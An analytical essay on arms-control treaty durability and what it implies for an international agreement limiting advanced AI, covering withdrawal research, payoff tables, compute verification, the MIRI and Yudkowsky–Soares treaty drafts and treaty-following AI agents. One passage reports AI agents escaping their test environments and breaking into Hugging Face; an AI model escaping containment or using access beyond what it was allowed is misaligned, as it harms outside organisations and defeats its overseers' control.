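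Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) come closer to measuring survival in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead when it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat. They then used a statistical model to estimate whether a member's exit in one year raised the organisation's risk of death in the next, allowing for factors such as its region, purpose and size.

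*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that the average exit made no clear difference to an organisation's risk of death, but that a founding member's exit raised the estimated risk about fivefold. That figure is imprecise because deaths are rare, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20 times. Exits by economically powerful states seemed to protect organisations, but the estimate is so extreme that it probably means no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. The results also depend on how the analysis is set up. An earlier draft found that the risk of death rises when a larger share of members leaves, but the published version does not.

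That study covers only organisations with a secretariat and at least three members, so it excludes the ABM and INF treaties, which created none. Heinkelmann-Wild's working paper includes agreements as well as organisations, but still only those with at least three members. It covers 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States left, refused to ratify what it had signed or cut off all its funding. An agreement or organisation counted as resilient if membership, commitment and meetings held steady over the next ten years, or as many of those years as had passed. About 65 per cent were resilient. The rate was 80 per cent for organisations and 55 per cent for agreements.

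Strong institutions had the largest effect in that study. A one-unit rise on an index of features such as precise rules, an independent secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce raised the chance of resilience by about 38 percentage points. The chance fell by about 29 percentage points where cooperation without the United States had little value, or where the United States actively undermined it. The second result matters most for arms control, because a treaty limiting American weapons is of little use once the United States has left.

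Bang-Jensen's dissertation complicates the first result because, in its data, precise rules and delegation to outside bodies made states more likely to leave. Both findings could be true if strong institutions lead to more exits but also survive them better. Governments may also build strong institutions where they already expect to cooperate for a long time, in which case the treaties may last because of the governments' commitment rather than the institutions. Neither study can rule that out.

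### The sceptics' case

Some strategists think the search for durable treaty terms is misguided. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rival states arm because of political conflicts, and that they won't give up weapons they may need while the conflict is serious. Once it fades, they can agree easily but hardly need an agreement.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, applies this argument to a century of American policy. It quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who said of the failed disarmament talks of 1925 to 1935 that armaments were "a symptom rather than a cause". Dodge adds that treaties constrain democracies more, because democracies obey them while authoritarian states ignore them when they become inconvenient. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties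 as it has usually practised them.

Much of the record supports Gray. The INF and CFE treaties came as the Cold War was ending, and the Washington Naval Treaty ended when Japan turned to conquest. Agreements that rivals signed when tensions were high often limited things neither side badly wanted, such as military bases in Antarctica, biological weapons or missile defences that didn't work. If treaties only record what states already want, their exit clauses and inspection rules matter little.

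Dodge's version is less reliable. Dodge claims that Japan and Germany built well beyond the Washington treaty's tonnage limits, but Germany was never a party. Dodge also claims that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, which the treaty allowed. The contrast between law-abiding democracies and cheating dictatorships fits the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But a democracy can also end a treaty by leaving it lawfully, and the United States has left three of the seven.

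### The institutionalist reply

Institutionalists, who think international rules have effects of their own, accept that states follow their interests. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions change which actions serve those interests. They make bargaining easier, give states information about what others are doing and make it more likely that the same governments will have to deal with each other again. Because creating an institution is harder than keeping one, states may maintain it even after the conditions that produced it have gone.

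Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, responded in 1961 to the idea that weapons are symptoms of conflict. According to Edelman's brief for CSBA, they agreed that weapons reflect conflicts but argued that weapons also feed them by shaping each side's fears and military incentives. A limit on weapons can therefore ease the rivalry that made it necessary. Edelman agrees more with Gray.

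Two of the seven treaties support this reply. The NPT can make staying unarmed the better choice for rivals by giving them more confidence in each other, without changing their basic aims. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed states' incentives directly. The sceptics' argument is strongest for two hostile great powers competing over weapons that both want, and much weaker for the many states that would hold back if others did.

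The timing of agreements also fits Gray's theory less neatly than his quip suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, less than three weeks after American forces began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. A sceptic can answer that both sides gave up little by accepting the ban, because the defences didn't work. But no treaty could count against the theory if we dismiss every agreement between enemies as unimportant and treat every important agreement as proof that the enmity had faded.

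### Evidence that would separate them

To avoid that problem, researchers would have to measure governments' interests before they know what happened to a treaty. Military budgets, procurement plans and internal documents could show how much each government wanted what the treaty banned. The sceptics are right if those records predict exits equally well whatever the treaty's terms, but the terms matter if governments with similar interests stay longer in treaties with inspectors or trade penalties.

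Compliance that goes against a government's interests would also be evidence that treaties themselves restrain governments. If treaties merely reflect interests, governments should withdraw from them or secretly violate them soon after those interests change. The United States wanted a national missile defence by the late 1990s but kept to the ABM Treaty until 2002, and the INF Treaty may have delayed Russia's deployment of the 9M729. Both cases suggest that treaties can delay a determined government for a few years, but not for decades.

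The expiry of New START in February 2026 offers a rarer kind of evidence, because the treaty ended on a date its negotiators had fixed rather than when one side chose to break out. If the United States and Russia stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for years without a legal limit, they probably would have done so without the treaty. A rapid build-up would suggest that the treaty had been restraining them. China's growing arsenal will make the result harder to interpret, since it gives the United States a reason to build that did not exist when the treaty was signed. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders will also find it harder to tell how many warheads either country has deployed.

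## Which treaty problem an AI agreement would resemble

An agreement to limit advanced AI would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, where almost all the leading developers are based. Going by the earlier treaties, it would last only if neither country had much to gain by breaking it. Their gain from breaking it would depend on whom the two governments expect advanced AI to endanger.

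Many American writers expect AI to endanger countries that fall behind. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead". If they are right, a state that broke an agreement could gain a decisive advantage. Others fear that developers will lose control of their own systems. That would endanger the developer's country too, just as ozone loss harmed the countries that made CFCs.

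### How the danger changes the incentives

Suppose two rival states can each race to build more advanced AI or hold back. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state that races alone gains 4 and the state left behind loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each wastes 1. If either state races, developers might also lose control of a system, in which case each state would lose 100. A 1 per cent chance of that lowers each state's expected payoff by 1, and a 10 per cent chance lowers it by 10.

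| Chance of losing control | State's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Hold back | 0 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| 1 per cent | Race | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 10 per cent | Hold back | 0 | −4 − 10 = −14 |
| 10 per cent | Race | 4 − 10 = −6 | −1 − 10 = −11 |

At 1 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −2 instead of 0. A treaty would have to overcome the same temptation to defect as in Barrett's pollution example. At 10 per cent, each state does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back. Two rivals under the NPT have the same incentives, and a treaty could help by giving each side confidence that the other will hold back. The incentives change at 4 per cent, where the expected loss equals the advantage of racing alone.

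The more dangerous AI seems, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. If the perceived danger is 5 per cent, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. At 10 per cent, a one-in-three chance is enough.

However, an agreement would be stable only if both Washington and Beijing believed in the danger. If one government puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the less worried one will race, and the more worried one then does better by racing too.

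The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added 10 percentage points, a worried state with a racing rival would get −21 by racing and −14 by holding back. It would therefore hold back, just as the United States had reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not.

Recent accidents have harmed both developers and outsiders. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The company also lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. These losses are far too small to outweigh a decisive military advantage, so the case for restraint still depends on a forecast of something much worse.

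Several AI company heads have called for a slower pace, but governments would have to sign the treaty. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* says that Washington would need to be serious about securing "reciprocal Chinese restraint". A government that would slow down if its rival did is closer to the 10 per cent case than the 1 per cent case.

Parrack argues that the United States would lose little by slowing its research, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. By Parrack's rough estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could give up some of that speed and still keep pace. In the example, if the United States' loss from being left behind were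 less than 1 instead of 4, it would hold back at 10 per cent danger even if China raced.

That argument gives China no reason to agree. A treaty that froze computing power at nine to one would leave China with a much smaller share than the three-fifths of American battleship tonnage that Japan accepted in 1922 and rejected twelve years later.

### Two tests for dual-use technology

Even if two governments wanted restraint, they would need a way to verify it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons to explain why states managed to limit some and not others. Almost all of these technologies also have civilian uses, so the paper tests for two factors that affect inspection.

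One factor is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to tell them apart.

The other factor is how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is widely used, inspectors will learn about much else while checking it, so states have more reason to keep them out.

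| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from 1970: almost no agreements |

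Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors gained could pose an unacceptable risk. Yet both governments accepted intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and its lack of inspectors fits the theory.

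A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this helped make the 1972 limits possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman attributed them mostly to better satellites.

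Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Any difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that states restrict what they do with AI instead of what they build. But other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

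Their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. Their data exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity. AI has a lot in common with both. The dead zone also contains only five technologies.

A treaty could limit all large-scale AI development, whatever its purpose, so that inspectors would not need to tell military from civilian uses. They would instead have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones, which often happens on the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make its AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. If it changed those shares to 19 and 51 per cent, its buildings would look much the same from outside. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check companies'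 figures, so even a treaty covering all AI development would expose commercial secrets, and possibly military work, to the people checking compliance.

### Counting chips

Outsiders can at least find the largest data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's biggest, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. They estimated that the site has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

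The true figure for the Chinese site could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Countries that relied on satellites to verify a treaty would have to accept errors of that size or send inspectors to count.

The gap between the United States and China is also wide. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at about seven times China's, somewhat below Parrack's estimate of nine. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think American export controls will probably keep Huawei from catching up by 2030. This gap makes a limit on computing power easier to enforce, because a country short of chips can't secretly set many aside.

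But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about twelve times the estimate for the Inner Mongolian site. Counting only the chips on each party's territory would miss these, so a treaty would have to count the chips each party uses as well as those it houses. The Montreal Protocol closed a similar gap by limiting both production and consumption.

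According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), the US government and American AI companies began trying to cut off this supply in November 2026. They also acted against chip smuggling and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

### A short lead and models anyone can copy

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. These estimates measure different things, since Raschka compared only publicly available models and American companies may have had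 stronger ones in private.

All of these leads are short by arms control standards. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, which is about as long as the American lead. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, China might catch up before anyone proved a violation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and says that Washington considered banning them but decided against it. Running or modifying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and nobody can recall the copies. A limit on training would therefore do nothing about models already released. It would help against outsiders only by preventing developers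 from building and then publishing more capable models.

### A fixed limit weakens every year

The computing power needed for a given AI result keeps falling as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a 2012 image recognition result took 44 times less computing power by 2019, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many AI tests on one scale and estimated that efficiency now improves about sixfold a year.

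Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) because models trained with that much computing are dangerous. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model halves every 16 months, a developer will need about a third as much after two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer will need only a thirty-sixth, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far below the limit.

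Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, showed in December 2026 that this is already a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the world's most capable models. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models (IT Home, *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, the company has recommended that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations.

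A lower limit would be much harder to police. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A developer would need about 32,000 of them to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, but only about 3,200 to perform 10²⁵. Satellites are much less likely to detect a site with 3,200 chips, and far more companies and governments could afford one.

Two writers on the forum LessWrong, neither with inside information, disagreed about how much the disclosure damaged the idea of a compute limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, which he guessed had taken about three times the 10²⁶ figure. If only the largest models are dangerous, a limit could still cover them for a while.

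A treaty could instead limit what models can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would pass each limit only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

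A rival would also struggle to verify a model's loss, because only the developer can measure it. The United States and Russia argued for years over the range of the 9M729 missile, even though they had radar tracks of its flights.

### Chips as the trade restriction

The Montreal Protocol got countries to join through trade restrictions, a fund and substitutes that companies could sell. Advanced chips are the best candidate for a similar trade restriction, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate their supply. A threat to withhold chips would also be credible for the same reason the Protocol's trade threat was, since countries limiting their own AI development would not want their chips to help others overtake them.

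But American export controls already apply to China whatever it does about AI safety. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, wants the United States to sell advanced computing power to the world, "just not to China". If China can't get chips whether or not it joins a treaty, chips give it no reason to join. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that joined could trade. For chips to work the same way, the United States would have to offer China more of them in return for limits and inspections. It would then give up part of the advantage that Parrack thinks makes slowing down feasible.

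The offer of chips will also lose bargaining value over the next few years. Export controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and better methods reduce how many it needs. At a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, a developer with one-ninth of its rival's computing power could, in about 15 months, match what the rival can do today, provided it learned of the new methods.

The closest substitute for more advanced AI is the AI that companies already sell. Under both Parrack's plan and Larsen and Dean's, companies would keep serving customers while spending less on new models. They could earn money from existing models for longer if their competitors were under the same limits, much as DuPont could sell substitutes once CFCs were being phased out everywhere. But a refrigerator with a substitute chemical still keeps food cold, while today's AI lacks the capabilities that an army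 or a competitor would want from a more advanced system.

A fund would suit countries with no leading AI developer. They would give up little by joining, and could receive chips or access to models in return, just as the NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. This aid could be misused, as nuclear technology can be, since a data centre built for hospitals could also train a banned model. China's main loss from joining would be strategic, and money could not make up for it.

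### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Vaynman and Volpe's findings suggest that inspection would be harder for AI than for nuclear technology. People often compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and come from a few complicated plants, but nuclear plants are isolated from most other military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but those secrets concerned only nuclear technology. Inspectors in a large AI data centre might learn about a country's banks, weapons research and intelligence services.

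A computing threshold for AI may be less stable than a threshold for uranium. The IAEA can use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its warning level year after year, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI model may fall by more than half within a year. Theft of a model may also be harder to detect, because copying it leaves the original untouched, whereas inspectors can discover missing uranium by weighing what remains.

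In another respect, the nuclear comparison may be too pessimistic. A government that builds a nuclear weapon expects to control how it is used, so the danger falls mainly on other countries. If a government believed that its own AI might escape its control, it would have a reason to hold back that nuclear powers have never had, even without inspectors to watch its rivals.

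## Terms proposed for AI agreements, tested against the record

The two fullest drafts of an AI treaty come from campaigners rather than governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They share much of their wording but give power to different people.

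| | MIRI's draft | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²²; restrictions on research that would make AI more capable | The same |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese officials, coordinated by a technical body | A new international agency |
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority |
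| Changing the limits | The technical body's head can act at once, but after 30 days both council members must agree | The same, but after 30 days a council majority is enough |
| Amending the text | The council's consent binds every party | Any party can block an amendment |
| Violations | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The same |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up its AI chips | The same |
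| Non-parties | No access to AI chips | The same |

### Limiting research as well as computing

The training ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, far below what companies use now. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025. To enforce the ban, both drafts would require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an unmonitored group of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level.

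That margin shrinks as training methods improve, by about threefold a year on Scher and colleagues' estimate. Both drafts therefore restrict research, which none of the seven treaties did to the same extent. The ABM Treaty, for example, banned testing certain defences but let scientists study them.

Officials would check the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. By MIRI's rough count, the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. Both drafts therefore protect whistleblowers and oblige parties to offer them asylum. Defectors did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, which gives this idea some support, but the first came forward 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered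 into force.

### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block the other from loosening the limits. This kind of veto has protected the Antarctic mining ban. But either country could also block the other from tightening them, and a fixed computing limit permits more capable AI every year unless the research ban works perfectly.

The book proposes a 15-member council that could tighten the limits by majority vote, even if the United States and China objected. The Montreal Protocol's parties accept majority decisions, but the CFE Treaty's members never let a majority make decisions about their armies. The United States and China would probably refuse to let a majority make these decisions about AI too.

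The veto weakens inspections more. Both drafts allow "challenge inspections", in which inspectors can enter a suspicious site within 24 hours. In MIRI's draft, the council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. For the two countries that matter most, the agreement would therefore have the same problem as the INF Treaty, which had no body to rule on violations. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority can order the inspection, just as a majority of the IAEA's board can find a state in non-compliance.

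The book's draft also protects secrets better than MIRI's. Its agency would keep the details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, which is how Coe and Vaynman suggest easing the trade-off between transparency and security. MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, because Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on judging the evidence themselves. They may be right, but each government would then learn a great deal about the other's AI industry.

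### Penalties that end in air strikes

Both drafts include penalties short of ending the treaty, which the INF Treaty lacked. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, any party may also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, and the council reviews it afterwards.

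Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but after the strikes damaged Iran's plants, inspectors lost track of its uranium. A trained model would be easier to hide than uranium, since anyone with access can copy it. A government that expects its declared data centres to be attacked also has a reason not to declare them. The threat of strikes is credible mainly against weaker states, because it is hard to believe that either the United States or China would let the other bomb its data centres without retaliating.

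### Leaving and staying out

Both drafts copy the supreme-interests clause but add a condition that no earlier arms control treaty had. Before leaving, a country must disable its AI chips or move them abroad. Even then, other countries could use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

North Korea left the NPT with its nuclear plants intact, which shows why the drafters want a government to hand over its chips before leaving. But a government that left to race ahead would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These could make leaving pointless, but they would also give a rival a way to cripple computers that banks and armed forces rely on. If Helfer is right that exit clauses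 work as insurance, such terms would make governments much less willing to join.

The drafts' best use of the record is their treatment of countries that don't join. As under the Montreal Protocol, a country that stayed out would lose access to goods it wanted. In the book's draft, members can normally buy chips from one another, while sales to non-members are normally refused. But neither draft has an article requiring a minimum number of ratifications, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that trade threats often fail without such a minimum.

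Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a way around this, since Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### When should the limits end?

The drafts contain little about when countries could safely resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in eight earlier agreements or families of agreements and found that none specified conditions for declaring its work done. Finke then graded seven methods of deciding when to raise a computing limit, on criteria including accuracy (how well the method tracks the real danger) and sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each government).

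| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
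| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety scores best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but experts don't agree on what would count as progress. The standard could be that hired attackers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output, or that researchers can fully explain the model's outputs from its internal workings. No developer can yet meet either standard for a leading model.

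Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them within the five years, they may extend the limit by two years or end the agreement.

This risks ending the way New START did. If Washington and Beijing disagreed after five years, either could end the limits by refusing to extend them. Finke also warns that companies confident the limits will expire could spend the final years preparing to race. The NPT let a majority of its parties decide on extension, so no single country could block it. Finke mentions a similar option, in which a chosen group of countries could approve an extension, but it would help only if the United States and China agreed to be bound by the group's decision.

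A safer default would be to keep the limits until the parties agreed to lift them, as with the Antarctic mining ban. Governments would be less willing to sign such an agreement, because they could be stuck with limits they no longer thought necessary.

### Four months' notice, or no exit at all

Finke would let a country leave after four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice on the day the outsider started building would be free to resume training about when the outsider was ready to begin.

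MIRI's 12-month notice period gives other countries time to disarm the one that is leaving, while Finke's four months let a law-abiding country leave quickly. Neither length has much support in the record, since the NPT has lasted with a three-month notice period. A short notice period also has a drawback in an agreement between two rivals. A computing limit restricts training but not construction, so a country could build new data centres during its notice period and use them the day the period ended.

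Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is a poor example, because it had an exit clause and Japan used it.

The legal argument for an exit clause is stronger. Without one, a country that wanted to leave would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules. Finke thinks an outsider catching up might count as a fundamental change of circumstances. But the convention excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators who left out the clause because they had considered this danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen.

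### How ready is verification?

Finding large data centres is the most developed part of verification. MIRI's plan would combine satellite images, electricity records, chip makers' sales data and visits. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s are usually easy to recognise from above because of their size, heat and power lines.

By MIRI's figures, a developer with 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 days. The chips would use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, so satellites could easily miss them. Sales records would help, but inspectors would still have to trace chips bought before the agreement.

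Checking what known chips are doing is harder. Both drafts start with people on site. The book's draft adds sealed cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check whether the results match. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder large-scale training more than the use of finished models.

Chips that report their own location or activity would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that current chips lack such tracking, that owners could refuse the necessary updates and that a determined government could probably defeat the security. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the book's draft requires the owner to switch them off, so the country under inspection bears the consequences of uncertainty. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, Russia kept its missile while the two sides argued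 about its range.

### AI agents that obey treaties

A different proposal, from the law article *Treaty-Following AI*, would have AI systems enforce agreements themselves. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) would obey a government's instructions except when doing so would violate a chosen treaty. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and would train them to follow the treaty in the same way.

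For example, two countries might agree that their agents won't attack each other's power grids. If an official ordered such an attack, the agent would refuse. Each country could then worry less about the other's intentions, and might not have to monitor its rival's use of AI as intrusively.

Treaty-following agents would need to interpret a treaty correctly and keep following it under pressure. *Treaty-Following AI* treats these as open technical and legal problems, along with whether a state is responsible for what its agents do. American officials spent years disputing what the ABM Treaty meant for lasers, and an agent trained by one government might well learn that government's interpretation.

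Proving that a government uses only agents that obey the treaty is even harder. The government could show inspectors a compliant system and run another in secret. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to the military computers that governments least want to open, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Agents that obey the treaty would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep its promise but feared that its own officials or machines might break it.

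### The case against a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets and impose costs on industry. It would also give governments lists of AI researchers and control over large computers, which an authoritarian state could abuse. They reply that unrestricted development could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply is good only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

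Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the chance nearer 1 per cent could reasonably think that halting research for decades would do more harm than good.

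A serious objection to an AI treaty is that a rival could cheat, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention. Colin Gray's argument also applies, since the United States and China are hostile powers competing for the same technology.

A treaty can be worth having even if it doesn't last forever. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years. A halt of that length could be enough if researchers used the time to make AI safe, though nobody knows how long that would take.

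### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing to either draft. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed US legislation instead of a treaty. Leading developers would have to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

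Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that smaller rivals might struggle to meet, but that doesn't show the rules are unnecessary. A national law could also prepare the way for a treaty, as the American ban on CFC aerosols did nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The proposed wait is slightly shorter than the lowest recent estimate of the American lead over China, but it would recur with each major advance.

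Trump and President Xi Jinping began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026. At a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about the systems MIRI wants to ban.

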